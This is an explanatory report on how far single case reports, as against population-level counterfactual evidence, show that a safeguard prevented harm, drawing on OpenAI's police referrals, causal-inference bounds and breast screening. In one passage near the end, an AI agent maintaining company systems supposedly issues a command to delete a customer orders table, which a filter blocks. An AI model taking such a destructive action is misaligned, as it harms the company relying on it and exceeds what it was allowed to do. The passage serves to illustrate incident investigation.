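# Judging safety measures by single cases and by population-level counterfactual evidence

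## What it means to say a safeguard prevented a harm

A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent or reduce harm, such as a seat belt, a content filter, an automatic brake or a report to the police. Arguments about safeguards usually start from a single event, such as a crash that an airbag softened or a threat that sat in a company's files for months while nobody passed it on. Statisticians and epidemiologists tend to start by comparing how often harm occurs among many people who have the safeguard and many who do not. Both kinds of evidence are useful, but they answer different questions, and much confusion about safety comes from using one kind to answer a question that requires the other.

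A recent statement by OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, is a fair example. On October 30, 2026, the company disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. It added that "these referrals are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news stories in support (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*).

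For that to be true, some of those users must have been on course to attack someone, and the police must have done something after the referral that they would not have done otherwise. It must also be true that nothing else would have stopped the attack, such as a relative phoning the police or the user losing interest or nerve. And since OpenAI was speaking of its referrals in general, the referrals must have stopped more attacks than they provoked. Police files can show what officers did, but most of the other conditions concern events that never happened.

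This missing half is called the counterfactual. It is what would have happened in the same situation if the safeguard had been absent (or present, if it was in fact absent). The news stories that OpenAI linked to are case reports, which are accounts of a single event, whether or not anyone investigated its causes. A case report can describe an apparent success, in which the safeguard acted and the feared harm did not follow, whatever the reason.

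When no harm follows a safeguard, the harm might not have happened without the safeguard either. OpenAI's leaders had earlier decided against reporting two users who alarmed staff, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user* summarises. One was a teenager in Texas who role-played shooting his classmates and uploaded a map of his school and pictures of himself with a gun. Employees know of no violence by him since. The other allegedly killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. If OpenAI had reported the teenager and no violence had followed, his case would now look like a disrupted plot.

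### Two outcomes, one of them hidden

Statisticians assign each person two potential outcomes, one with the safeguard and one without it, and treat both as fixed before anyone decides whether to apply it. After the decision, only one of the two outcomes can ever be observed.

The table below does this for ten invented chatbot users who have talked about hurting somebody. The company refers persons 1 to 5 to the police and takes no action on persons 6 to 10. Observed entries are in bold, and entries that nobody can ever observe are in brackets.

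| Person | Referred? | Outcome with a referral | Outcome without a referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | **attack** | (attack) |
| 2 | yes | **no attack** | (attack) |
| 3 | yes | **no attack** | (no attack) |
| 4 | yes | **no attack** | (no attack) |
| 5 | yes | **no attack** | (no attack) |
| 6 | no | (attack) | **attack** |
| 7 | no | (no attack) | **attack** |
| 8 | no | (no attack) | **no attack** |
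| 9 | no | (no attack) | **no attack** |
| 10 | no | (no attack) | **no attack** |

The company has four apparent successes, persons 2 to 5, but the referral changed the outcome only for person 2. The other three would have done nothing even without it, and an outside observer could not tell the four cases apart.

Someone who sees only the bold entries can still learn something by counting. Of the five users whom the company referred, one attacked; of the five whom it left alone, two did. This is population-level evidence: a comparison of how often harm occurs in groups with and without the safeguard. Here it happens to give the right answer, since referring all ten would lead to two attacks and referring none of them would lead to four. (With groups of five that is luck. Real studies need far more people.)

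Each of those rates is a count of harms divided by a denominator, the number of opportunities for harm. Depending on the safeguard, the denominator might be miles, users or runs of a program. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) explains why a count is nearly useless without one. If reported AI harms double in a year, the systems may be failing more often, people may be detecting or reporting more of the failures, or AI use may have doubled. OpenAI did not give a total number of users or conversations with which to compare its 200 referrals.

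Another factor is the base rate, which is how often the harm occurs in the relevant group before anyone considers the details of a case. Among the ten invented users, the rate without referrals is four in ten, which is unrealistically high. It is presumably far lower among real people who say violent things to a chatbot, and the lower it is, the larger the share of apparent successes that would have happened anyway.

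People easily forget base rates when the cases are vivid. In March 2021 several countries paused the AstraZeneca vaccine against Covid-19 because a few recipients had developed blood clots. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) recounts that such clots turned out to be rarer among the vaccinated than in the general population. Attention then moved to one unusual kind of clot, in the veins that drain the brain. Dawid and Musio saw no evidence of causation there either, but in April 2021 the European Medicines Agency concluded that unusual clots with low blood platelets should be counted among the vaccine's very rare side effects. The case reports had reflected a real effect, but detecting it required comparing the right kind of clot with its own base rate.

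Even a rate with a proper denominator does not show what caused the harm. Suppose the company is good at spotting danger and refers only persons 1, 2, 6 and 7. Persons 1 and 6 still attack, and none of the six people it does not refer attacks. The referrals have stopped half of the attacks that would otherwise have happened, but a comparison of the two groups would suggest that referrals cause attacks. Dawid and Musio describe the same problem in medicine, where a doctor gives one of two treatments mainly to sicker patients and that treatment then looks worse than it is. Statisticians call this confounding. Assigning the safeguard at random avoids it, apart from chance differences between the groups. Otherwise, the analyst has to know what guided the choice and adjust for it.

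### What people use a case to argue

A case report can serve as support for at least four claims, and they need quite different evidence.

The most modest claim is that something can happen, and one well-documented case is enough to prove it. If a user has coaxed bomb-making instructions out of a chatbot with a filter, then the filter can fail, however many harmful requests the chatbot has refused. But the event has to be one that a witness could have seen. An arrest after a referral proves that referrals can lead to arrests, but not that they can prevent murders, because no one can see whether a murder would have happened without the referral.

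Dawid and Musio's running example is a lawsuit over the cholesterol drug Lipitor. More than three thousand women sued its maker, Pfizer, saying that the drug had given them diabetes. They had to establish both that Lipitor can cause diabetes (general causation) and that it had caused each woman's diabetes (specific causation). The number of cases alone could not prove general causation, because women who have never taken Lipitor get diabetes too. The court found general causation unproven at doses of 10, 20 and 40 milligrams and open to argument only at 80.

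People also use a case to explain how something happened. The evidence then comes from the event itself, in logs, recordings, wreckage and interviews. An investigator might establish that a message set off an alert on a Tuesday, that a reviewer read it the same evening, and that officers found a rifle at the user's home two days later. Population-level evidence is little help with this, and a thorough investigator can explain much of what happened without it.

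Claiming that the safeguard made the difference in this case is a bigger step. It requires both the sequence of events and a defensible view of what would have happened without the safeguard. A loaded rifle and a date in a diary suggest an attack was more likely than idle talk would, and the record of similar people also helps, but neither shows what this person would have done without the safeguard.

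Saying that a safeguard prevented a harm also requires choosing what "without the safeguard" means. OpenAI is giving ChatGPT the ability to end chats in which a user fixates on violence, and Constantin (2026) reported in *ChatGPT teen safety* that the company may pause the account if that keeps happening. A referral could therefore be compared with pausing the user's account or with letting the user go on chatting, and it might have prevented a harm relative to only one of these. Dawid and Musio raise the same difficulty about a Lipitor patient they call Juanita, who took 80 milligrams a day for three years. A court would have to decide whether to imagine her taking no Lipitor, 40 milligrams a day, or 80 milligrams a day for only two years.

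Courts sometimes simply choose which imagined world to compare with the actual one. When American states sued tobacco companies for hiding the dangers of smoking, the companies could argue that honest warnings would have raised health costs, because people who give up smoking live longer. Courts have usually refused to hear this argument. They compare the actual world with an imagined one in which people live exactly as long as they did but in better health. Dawid, Musio and Fienberg (2013), in *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality*, conclude that the question itself mixes policy with science.

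Last, people use cases to argue that a safeguard works well in general. That claim needs population-level evidence, with denominators and comparison groups that are alike apart from the safeguard. More case reports do not supply it, because nobody writes a report about the person who had no safeguard and did nothing. Prevent, the British scheme that takes referrals of people at risk of radicalisation, is far larger than OpenAI's scheme and received a record 10,293 referrals in the year to September 2025. The National Audit Office's *Stronger Home Office oversight needed as Prevent referrals hit record high* says the scheme has a positive effect on many of the people it supports, but that it is "inherently difficult to prove" that Prevent reduces terrorism.

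### The effects of causes and the causes of effects

Philip Dawid, a statistician at Cambridge, has argued since a 2000 paper that "does it work?" and "did it work here?" are separate problems that need separate tools. He calls the first the effects of causes and the second the causes of effects. John Stuart Mill drew the same distinction in 1843 and warned that the causes of effects are much harder to study. Dawid and his co-authors think most later writers ignored this warning.

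In their example, a large, well-run trial has found that 30% of headaches go away within half an hour if the patient takes aspirin, and 12% if she does not. Ann has a headache and wonders whether to take aspirin. If she resembles the patients in the trial, those are her chances, so she should take it. She needs only these two forecasts, and neither is a counterfactual, because she has not yet chosen and either could still come true. Dawid describes this kind of reasoning as "hypothetical forecasting" in *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023).

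Now suppose that Ann took the aspirin and her headache went away. To tell whether the aspirin was the cause, we would need to know whether the headache would have gone away without it, and nobody can find that out once she has taken it. For this reason, Dawid (2014) holds in *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* that some counterfactual reasoning seems unavoidable when studying the causes of effects, but is not needed when studying the effects of causes.

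A bigger trial would not resolve Ann's case, because a trial measures how many people recover with aspirin and how many recover without it. Researchers never see both outcomes in the same person, so they cannot tell from the trial how a person's outcome with aspirin relates to that person's outcome without it.

The table of ten chatbot users illustrates this if we change four of the bracketed entries and none of the bold ones. Person 1 would now have stayed peaceful without a referral, so the referral provoked him, and person 3 would have attacked without one. A referral would have stopped person 6 and provoked person 8. There are still two attacks if the company refers everybody and four if it refers nobody, so a perfect trial with millions of such people would give the same result for both versions. But the referral now accounts for two of the company's four apparent successes, persons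 2 and 3, instead of one. Data on other people can at best narrow the answer for a single case to a range.

According to Mint, OpenAI argued internally that reporting users too readily would itself cause harm, such as distress to a young person and their family when police arrive unannounced. A referral might also provoke someone to attack. That would be a much more serious harm, and nobody can rule it out by looking at the cases that went well.

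The computer scientist Judea Pearl does not accept that the two problems need different tools. He treats both with one kind of model, in which a person's outcome follows exactly from the treatment and a set of background factors. Anyone who knew the equations could hold Ann's background factors fixed, remove the aspirin and calculate the result. Dawid grants that this works for the effects of causes, but objects that for the causes of effects the answer rests on assumptions that no data can test. Dawid and Musio add that the background factors would have to be extraordinarily detailed to determine the outcome completely. How much this matters probably depends on the safeguard, because engineers know a great deal about what a car does when its brakes stay off, but nobody has equations that predict what a teenager with a grudge will do.

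We can know how well a safeguard works in general without knowing whether it prevented harm in a particular case. In 2010 the French health agency extrapolated from two studies of heart-valve disease and attributed around 500 deaths over thirty years to Mediator, a diabetes drug that many people took to lose weight. Dawid and colleagues imagine a woman with damaged heart valves who took the drug and sues the manufacturer. Even if the studies were flawless, they would be only indirectly relevant to whether the drug damaged her valves.

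Conversely, proof that a safeguard prevented harm in one case doesn't show that it prevents more harm than it causes overall. Suppose investigators established beyond doubt that a referral stopped person 2. In the altered version of the table, referring everybody stops four attacks and provokes two. With three more people like person 8, referring everybody would stop four attacks and provoke five, even though the referral still stopped person 2.

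## How likely it is that a given success was due to the safeguard

We can't determine from data on other people whether a referral stopped one particular attack, but we can use simple arithmetic to put bounds on the probability that it did. This is called the probability of necessity, the chance that harm would have followed without the safeguard, given that the safeguard was present and no harm followed. Pearl defined it formally in 1999, and Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out how narrowly it can be bounded using statistical data. Their examples concern harms, such as a patient who took a drug and died, but the algebra is the same when the outcome is the absence of harm.

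The calculation requires the risk of harm without the safeguard, p0, and the risk with it, p1. Both have to come from a fair comparison, ideally a randomised trial.

Suppose the risk of harm is 10% without the safeguard (p0) and 4% with it (p1). Of 1,000 people who have the safeguard, 40 come to harm and 960 do not. Without it, 100 would have come to harm. How many of the 960 did the safeguard save?

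The safeguard saved at least 60 people, because the number harmed fell from 100 to 40. It could have saved more if it also injured people who would otherwise have been fine. For example, if it saved 70 and injured 10, the total harmed would still be 40. At most, it saved all 100 people who would have been harmed without it, in which case the 40 who were harmed would all have been safe without it. So the safeguard saved between 60 and 100 of the 960 people who came to no harm, or between 6.3% and 10.4%.

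In general, the share of apparent successes that are real lies between

max(0, (p0 − p1) / (1 − p1)) and min(1, p0 / (1 − p1)).

The zero and the one are there because a share can't be negative or exceed 100%. Tian and Pearl proved that these limits are as tight as the two rates allow, so narrowing them requires more data or more assumptions.

This safeguard cuts the risk by 60%, which most people would consider excellent, yet about nine in ten of its apparent successes would have turned out fine anyway. The figures are compatible because the 60% is a share of the 100 people who would have been harmed without the safeguard, while the nine in ten is a share of all 960 apparent successes.

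The share of real successes is higher in a more dangerous case, such as a user who has a loaded rifle and has set a date for an attack. Suppose that 90% of such people attack someone if nobody intervenes, and 30% do if the police visit. Out of 1,000 such people, 700 do nothing after the visit, and the visit stopped at least 600 of them, so between 86% and 100% of the 700 are real successes. The visit cuts the risk by two-thirds, only slightly more than the 60% in the first example, so nearly all of the difference in the share of real successes comes from how dangerous the situation already was. In the table, the effect stays at exactly 60% and only the danger changes.

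| Risk without the safeguard | Risk with it | Share of apparent successes that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.04% | 0.06% to 0.1% |
| 1% | 0.4% | 0.6% to 1% |
| 10% | 4% | 6.3% to 10.4% |
| 50% | 20% | 37.5% to 62.5% |
| 90% | 36% | 84% to 100% |

Someone who wants to show that a safeguard worked in a given case should therefore focus mostly on showing how great the danger already was. OpenAI has not said what share of the users it refers would otherwise have attacked someone, and it probably can't know. If the share were one in a hundred, only about two of 200 referrals could have prevented an attack, even if referrals always worked. The company might still be right about the two cases it publicises, because the danger in those cases may have been far above average. But showing this would take evidence of the danger, and most of that evidence is missing from an account that covers only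 the referral and the arrest.

### Safeguards that sometimes cause the harm

The lower limit of 6.3% is the exact answer if the safeguard never harms anyone who would have been safe without it. Statisticians call this assumption monotonicity. If it holds, a drop of 60 harms per thousand people means that the safeguard saved exactly 60 of them.

Monotonicity has to hold for every person, which is a strong assumption because safeguards sometimes cause harm. In the 1990s, front airbags killed some small children in low-speed crashes they would otherwise have survived. An automatic brake can react to a shadow and give the driver following the car no time to stop. The AstraZeneca vaccine caused blood clots in rare cases, and a police visit might provoke an attack.

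A safeguard of this kind can save people even when it makes no difference on average. Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, imagine a trial in which 10% of patients die with a drug and 10% die without it. The trial would look the same whether the drug did nothing or saved 10% of patients and killed a different 10%. With both risks at 10%, the formula gives a range from zero to 11%, so as many as one in nine of the survivors who took the drug might owe their lives to it. If the drug also relieves pain, anybody would want it if it had no effect on survival, but if it saved some patients and killed others, only those desperate enough to risk death would.

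The same problem affects the "number needed to treat", a figure doctors often use for how many people must receive a treatment to prevent one bad outcome. They usually calculate it by dividing 1 by the difference between the two risks, which gives about 17 in our example. Mueller and Pearl point out that this is right only under monotonicity. Otherwise the true number could be anything from 10 to 17, because the safeguard may cause some harms while preventing more than the net figure reflects.

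The argument so far has treated each person's two outcomes as fixed in advance. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, allow an outcome to depend partly on chance even when every relevant fact about the person is settled. Suppose that everybody has the same 10% risk without the safeguard and the same 4% risk with it, and that the rest is luck. If someone came through safely with the safeguard, we learn nothing from that about how she would have fared without it, so the chance that she would have come to harm is p0, or 10%. This is well above the 6.3% we get from monotonicity, even though the safeguard doesn't raise anybody's risk, but it is still inside the original range. Watson and Beckers prove that allowing for chance does not, by itself, change the limits of that range.

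### Whose risk is it?

A risk like p0 describes a group, and everyone belongs to many groups. A 19-year-old man who types threats into a chatbot is one of all the users whom the software flags. He is also one of the flagged users who have named a target, and perhaps one of the few who have named a target and own a gun. If the risk of an attack is 0.1% in the first group, 1% in the second and 50% in the third, then according to the table, the chance that a referral made the difference is about 0.1%, 1% or 50%, depending on the group used. Each figure is correct for its group, but no calculation can decide which group is the right one for him. This is called the reference class problem.

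Choosing the narrowest group helps up to a point. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) derived tighter limits by using measured characteristics of the people in a study. In the earlier example, the safeguard cuts the risk for 1,000 people from 10% to 4%. Suppose 100 of them are in serious danger and the safeguard cuts their risk from 90% to 30%, while the average risk of the other 900 is about 1.1% with or without it. The totals are the same as before. The safeguard saved between 60 and 70 of the 100, and at most 10 of the 900, because only 10 of those would have been harmed without it. The upper limit for the whole group therefore falls from 100 people to 80, and we now know that the large majority of the people it saved are in the small group.

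But each further detail leaves fewer people to compare him with. With enough details, the group contains only the man himself, and we can't calculate a rate from one person.

To judge what caused one person's outcome, expert witnesses treat that person as a random member of a group. *INFERENCE*, a guide to causal analysis for medical lawsuits, gives the example of a lifelong smoker with lung cancer. Smokers get the disease about 25 times as often as non-smokers, so the expert concludes that smoking very probably caused it. Statistics aren't needed when the cause is obvious, as with a knife wound through the heart. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* adds that this reasoning works only if the person really is a random draw from the group. The cases people argue over are rarely random draws. We hear about a particular chatbot user because something about him stood out, and whatever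 stood out may well have changed his risk.

Tian and Pearl illustrate the difficulty with an invented patient, Mr B, who has so far survived a disease without taking a certain painkiller and wonders whether it would be safe to start. In a survey, 2 of every 1,000 patients who chose the drug died. In a trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients assigned to it died. Mr B differs from both groups because he decided against the drug and is still alive, so neither rate gives his own risk. Using the survey and the trial together, Tian and Pearl put his risk of dying from the switch between 0.2% and 3.1%. Measuring it directly would require another trial, on people who had avoided the drug so far.

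### Adding what people choose for themselves

Researchers normally distrust surveys like this because of confounding, but Tian and Pearl found a use for that confounding. People's choices may reflect aspects of their health that nobody measured, and a trial can help reveal those aspects.

Another invented patient, Mr A, took the painkiller and died, and the manufacturer is being sued. In the trial, 16 in 1,000 people died with the drug and 14 in 1,000 without it, so the drug seems to be responsible for only 2 in 16 deaths among those who took it, or 12.5%. In the survey, 2 of the 1,000 people who chose the drug died, as did 28 of the 1,000 who avoided it. The trial suggests that 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if nobody had taken the drug. The deaths among those who avoided it account for all 28, so the 2 people who chose the drug and died would have lived without it. Adding the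 survey to the trial therefore raises the probability that the drug killed Mr A from 12.5% to 100%.

Mueller and Pearl give the example of an invented drug for a deadly disease. In a trial, 49% of patients survive with the drug and 21% without it, and the results for men and women are nearly the same. The trial alone implies that the drug would save between 28% and 49% of patients of either sex. A survey then finds that 70% of men choose the drug, and that the survival rate is 70% both among men who choose it and among men who don't.

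Of 1,000 men, 700 choose the drug and 490 of them survive, while 300 avoid it and 210 of them survive. According to the trial, 490 would survive if all 1,000 took the drug, and 210 would survive if nobody did. The men who chose the drug already account for all 490, so every avoider would have died on it, including the 210 who survived without it. The avoiders likewise account for all 210 who would survive if nobody took the drug, so none of the men who chose it would have lived without it. The drug would therefore save the 490 survivors who chose it, or 49% of the men, and kill the 210 survivors who avoided it, or 21%.

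Women choose the drug just as often, but only 27% of those who take it survive. By the same reasoning, the drug saves 28% of women and kills none. Among the trial participants who took the drug and survived, it saved all of the men but only 57% of the women.

The male figures can also be used to test for monotonicity, the assumption that the treatment never kills anybody. If it holds, survival among people who choose for themselves must lie between survival with nobody treated and survival with everybody treated. Among men who choose for themselves, 70% survive, which is more than the 49% who survive when everybody takes the drug, so the drug must be killing some of them. A treatment that passes this test may still be killing people.

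Exact answers like these are rare. Tian and Pearl call their own figures contrived, and Mueller and Pearl adjusted one of theirs slightly to get a clean result. Watson and Beckers keep the trial from Mueller and Pearl's example but invent a less convenient survey, and the limits on the share of patients whom the drug saves then narrow only from 28–49% to 28–44%. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, object to the whole approach and note that the limits shrink to a single value only in very special cases. They would decide whether to treat someone by comparing the two forecasts, as Ann did with her aspirin.

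The method also assumes that a person would have the same outcome whether they chose the drug or a researcher assigned it to them. Mueller and Pearl concede that clinicians rarely rely on this assumption, because taking part in a study changes patients' hopes and fears, and because trials recruit unusual patients. With police referrals, the company's choice of whom to report could replace the patient's choice, but only if somebody also ran a trial that selected whom to report at random.

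### Harms that come later instead of never

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins raise a different objection to inferring individual causes from group rates. In *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (1988), they imagine a group of former soldiers who were exposed to radiation from a nuclear test. Within 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, when only 18 would have done so without the radiation. These figures don't establish that radiation caused exactly 6 of the 24 cases, or that each man with leukaemia has a 25% chance of being one of its victims.

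The radiation may have given six men leukaemia and had no effect on anyone else. Or it may have brought on every case five years early. In that case, it harmed all 24 men: without it, six would have fallen ill after the 20 years ended, and the other 18 would still have fallen ill within the 20 years, but later than they did. Both possibilities predict 24 cases instead of 18, so a larger study could not tell us which occurred. We would need to know how radiation causes leukaemia.

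Courts care about this because they often count bringing an illness forward as causing it. American courts have often held a defendant responsible only if the exposure more than doubled the risk, reasoning that the exposure then more likely than not caused the illness. Radiation raised the soldiers' risk by a third, so all 24 men would lose under this rule, even in the scenario where it took healthy years from every one of them. Greenland (1999), in *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*, complained that experts make this mistake so often that it has entered judicial precedents and legislation.

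Greenland and Robins note that the same holds for prevention, with delay in place of acceleration. Suppose a police visit makes every would-be attacker put off the attack for some months. Out of 1,000 people, 100 would have attacked within the year and only 40 do. At the end of the year, the visits appear to have stopped 60 people, although they also delayed the other 40. If those 60 attack the following spring, the visits appear to have stopped no one by the end of the second year. So whether a case counts as a success can depend on when the count is made. Where timing matters, Greenland and Robins recommend measuring it directly, for example as the average number of years of life lost. For a safeguard, that would be the average delay. Delay can be valuable if it gives a family or a doctor time to step in.

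### How far one case should change our minds

The discussion so far has assumed that p0 and p1 are known. Often they aren't, and people cite a case to argue that the safeguard works. To see how much evidence a single case can provide, suppose the safeguard either cuts the risk from 10% to 4% or does nothing, leaving the risk at 10%.

Suppose we pick one protected person at random and find that nothing bad happened. The probability of this was 96% if the safeguard works and 90% if it doesn't. The first divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, about 1.07, and we should multiply our odds that the safeguard works by this number. Someone who thought the safeguard had a 50% chance of working should now think it has about a 52% chance.

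If the person did come to harm, the ratio is 4% divided by 10%, or 0.4, and the same observer's confidence should drop from 50% to 29%. It would take about 14 uneventful cases to offset that one failure. If the harm is a hundred times rarer, with risks of 0.1% and 0.04%, a failure counts exactly as much as before, but it takes about 1,500 uneventful cases to offset it.

When harm is likely, a success can be strong evidence. With the rifle owner's risks of 90% and 30%, an outcome without harm has a likelihood ratio of 7 and should move the observer from 50% to almost 88%.

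All this depends on picking the case without regard to how it ended. Among a million protected people, some will come to harm even if the safeguard is excellent, so learning that such a person exists is hardly evidence of anything. The same is true of a success that a company picked because it was a success.

A cautious observer also has to combine her doubt about whether the safeguard works with her doubt about whether it prevented a harm in this case. Suppose she began by giving it a 50% chance of working and has just seen one uneventful case at the 10% level of danger. She now gives it a 52% chance of working. If it works and never harms anyone, there is a 6.3% chance that it prevented a harm in this case. If it doesn't work, there is no chance. The overall probability that it prevented a harm here is therefore about 3%.

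### Did the mammogram save her life?

The apparent successes of breast screening are very persuasive. A mammogram finds a tumour, surgeons remove it, and ten years later the woman is healthy and says the scan saved her life. Welch and Frankel (2011), in *Likelihood That a Woman With Screen-Detected Breast Cancer*, estimated how often such a claim is true.

One estimate of this likelihood uses figures for American women aged 50. Cancer registries implied that 2,990 in every 100,000 would get breast cancer over the next ten years, and a national survey suggested that screening finds 64% of the cancers in that age group, or about 1,910. Over 20 years, 990 of the 100,000 women would die of breast cancer. If screening had already reduced deaths by 20%, there would have been about 1,240 without it, so screening would prevent about 250. Dividing 250 by 1,910 gives a 13% chance that a woman whose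 cancer was found by screening avoided dying of breast cancer because of it.

The 250 corresponds to p0 − p1 in the formula. It is a net figure, so if screening also causes some breast cancer deaths, it must save more than 250 women. Welch and Frankel divided by all the women with screen-detected cancer, including those who later died of it, whereas the formula divides by the survivors only. This makes little difference, since if one in ten of the women died, the share among the survivors would be 14.5%.

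The result depends heavily on how much screening reduces deaths. At age 50, it is 3% if screening reduces deaths by 5%, and 17% if it reduces them by 25%. Across ages 40 to 70, it ranges from 2.5% to 24%. Welch and Frankel thought the low end more realistic, because the trials that found reductions of 20% to 25% were more than 25 years old and treatment had improved since. Early detection helps a woman less if her doctor can still cure a lump she finds herself. They put the true share "well below 10%".

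They made some generous assumptions, among them that every woman already goes for screening and that the benefit lasts ten years after screening stops. If the benefit lasts only five years, the 13% falls to 9%. Other errors could have made the 13% too low. The 64% comes from what women told interviewers, and if screening finds only half of all cancers, the 13% rises to 17%. They also assumed that breast cancer was not becoming more common, and acknowledged that if it was, they had underestimated the benefit.

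Imaging Technology News (2012) reported American radiologists' objections to a later paper by Archie Bleyer and Welch, which assumed that without screening breast cancer would have become 0.5% more common each year. The radiologists put the growth at 1% a year over several decades. They also thought screening was more effective than its critics say. Barbara Monsees of the American College of Radiology, in a statement on another study that radRounds republished, said that trials had proved a reduction in deaths of at least 30%. Even with a 30% reduction, Welch and Frankel's calculation implies that only about 22% of women with cancer detected by screening at age 50 owe their lives to the scan.

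Researchers who favour screening have arrived at similar shares. Duffy and colleagues (2010), in *Absolute numbers of lives saved and overdiagnosis in breast cancer screening*, used a Swedish trial and the English screening programme to estimate that screening saves the lives of 9% to 13% of the women who get a diagnosis. As they say, this is a substantial benefit, equivalent to 5.7 to 8.8 deaths prevented for every 1,000 women screened over 20 years. The share is much smaller among all women who attend screening. According to Lee and Peters (2013), in *Letter in response to "Cherry-picking of evidence fails to accurately show extent of overdiagnosis"*, an independent British panel estimated that screening prevents one death for every 180 women who attend. So a woman whose scans find no problem has far less reason to credit screening with saving her life than a woman whose scan found a tumour.

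The two sides disagree much more about overdiagnosis, which means finding cancers that would never have caused symptoms or death. Duffy and colleagues estimated about one overdiagnosed woman for every two deaths prevented. *Benefits and harms of breast cancer screening*, a 2023 cohort study, estimated five for every four, and Welch and Frankel cited estimates from two to ten for every one. An overdiagnosed woman has surgery she didn't need and is very likely to survive, so her case looks like a success. Welch and Frankel describe a self-reinforcing cycle in which overdiagnosis creates more survivors who credit screening, and their stories persuade more women to get screened. Similarly, if a company started referring twice as many harmless users to the police, more of its referrals would end peacefully.

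## What a closely investigated case can establish

So far, this report has treated a case as one person drawn from a group, who either came to harm or didn't. Someone who investigates the case can learn far more, such as the order of events, who knew what at the time, and which other explanations the facts rule out.

### How single cases reveal new harms

Medical researchers usually rank randomised trials as the strongest evidence and case reports as the weakest. The Dutch epidemiologist Jan Vandenbroucke accepts this ranking only for testing whether a treatment does what doctors hope. In *Observational Research, Randomised Trials, and Two Views of Medical Science* (2008), he reverses it for discovering something new, because nobody can design a trial around a side effect that nobody has thought of. *The clinical case report* recounts how a 1961 letter to the *Lancet* gave the medical profession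 its first warning that thalidomide, a sedative many pregnant women took for nausea, was damaging babies in the womb.

Trials are also too small to detect rare harms. Nayak (2010), in *The significance of case reports in biomedical publication*, notes that finding an event that affects fewer than one patient in 1,000 takes a study of more than 3,000 people. If the risk is exactly one in 1,000, there is still a 5% chance that none of 3,000 patients will have the event.

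Vandenbroucke (2001), in *In Defense of Case Reports and Case Series*, cites a review in which 35 of 47 anecdotal reports of side effects proved "clearly correct" on further investigation, whereas critics hold that most ideas from case reports turn out to be wrong. He considers the reports' record amazingly good, though he found no sign that anyone had repeated the review. The review also doesn't measure how many side effects doctors never noticed. Vandenbroucke takes a "rule of four" from research on workplace poisons. Under this rule, people tend to discover a hazard unprompted only if it at least quadruples the risk and one doctor or agency sees at least four cases within a fairly short time. A hazard that raises the risk of a common disease by a third would probably escape notice.

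Case reports are much better at revealing a treatment's harms than its benefits. Evidence of benefit is open to confounding, since sicker patients tend to get more treatment. But a doctor can't foresee that a patient who has never had penicillin will get a rash from ampicillin, so the risk of a rash doesn't affect who gets the drug. The same is largely true of safeguards. When an airbag kills a small child in a low-speed crash, investigators can examine the injury and find little else that would explain it, whereas a child whom an airbag saved looks like any other child who survived a crash.

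### Cartwright's poisoning

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright defends case evidence more broadly. In *Single Case Causes*, Cartwright (2015) argues that we reach conclusions about single cases all the time, and often with good reason. She is replying to the many advocates of trials who think the missing counterfactual makes it impossible to know whether a treatment worked for a particular person.

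One of her examples is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, which NASA's investigators traced to a failed seal in a booster rocket. They had film of smoke escaping from the joint at lift-off, and they didn't need a second shuttle for comparison. The next shuttle to fly had redesigned boosters and came home safely, but that was only weak evidence that the redesign worked, since 24 missions had come home safely with the old design.

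Cartwright thinks we can investigate apparent successes as well as disasters, even though an averted disaster leaves no wreckage to examine. She imagines that she swallows poison by accident, takes an emetic (a drug that causes vomiting), vomits violently and stays well. She then looks for evidence that the emetic saved her. Other explanations look weak because few people survive this poison, and she had taken no antidote and built up no tolerance. She took the emetic before her stomach had absorbed too much, and the expected vomiting followed. The vomit contained a lot of poison, as we would expect if the emetic had worked. Her mild symptoms also fit the amount of poison still in her body.

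This is a strong case, and Cartwright didn't have to compare herself with another poisoned person to make it. But it depends on a base rate, which is that few people survive the poison. If most people survived it, poison in the vomit would still show that the emetic had removed some, but not that it had saved her life.

Cartwright accepts that her method doesn't help when nobody knows how the cause produces its effect. We know roughly how an emetic works, but much less about how a police visit changes the mind of someone planning an attack. A useful trace would be a private message from the planner telling a friend he dropped the plan because the police came. An arrest is weaker evidence, because officers can arrest someone who would never have acted.

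Occasionally, physical evidence from a single case is enough to establish cause. If a kidney stone is made of the drug the patient was taking, no control group is needed to show that the drug caused it. Smith (2008), in *Why do we need Cases Journal?*, notes that the pharmacologist Jeff Aronson and others have described circumstances in which a case report can be definitive.

### Process tracing, step by step

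Political scientists can't run trials of wars or revolutions, so they have developed a method for investigating single cases, which they call process tracing. The investigator lists the rival explanations, works out what traces each would leave, and looks for those traces.

Suppose a company lets an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, maintain its computer systems. A filter checks every command before it runs. At 14:02, the filter blocks a command to delete a table of customer orders, and the company says the filter saved its data.

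An investigator starts by asking why else the orders might have survived. The agent's account may not have had permission to delete anything, in which case the access records for 14:02 should show this. Or the command may have been aimed at a test copy, and should then contain the address of a test server.

She can check these things only if the company kept the records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) matches each suspected cause of an incident to the information needed to test it, such as activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) adds records of the organisation's decisions. From these she might learn that an employee had widened the agent's permissions a week earlier.

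Some traces are more informative than others. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, describes four tests that the political scientist Stephen Van Evera devised and Andrew Bennett developed further. Failing a hoop test counts heavily against an explanation, but passing does little to prove it. Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports an explanation, but failing does little to weaken it, since a guilty person may have thrown the gun away. A straw-in-the-wind test provides weak evidence whether the explanation passes or fails, while a doubly decisive test provides strong evidence either way.

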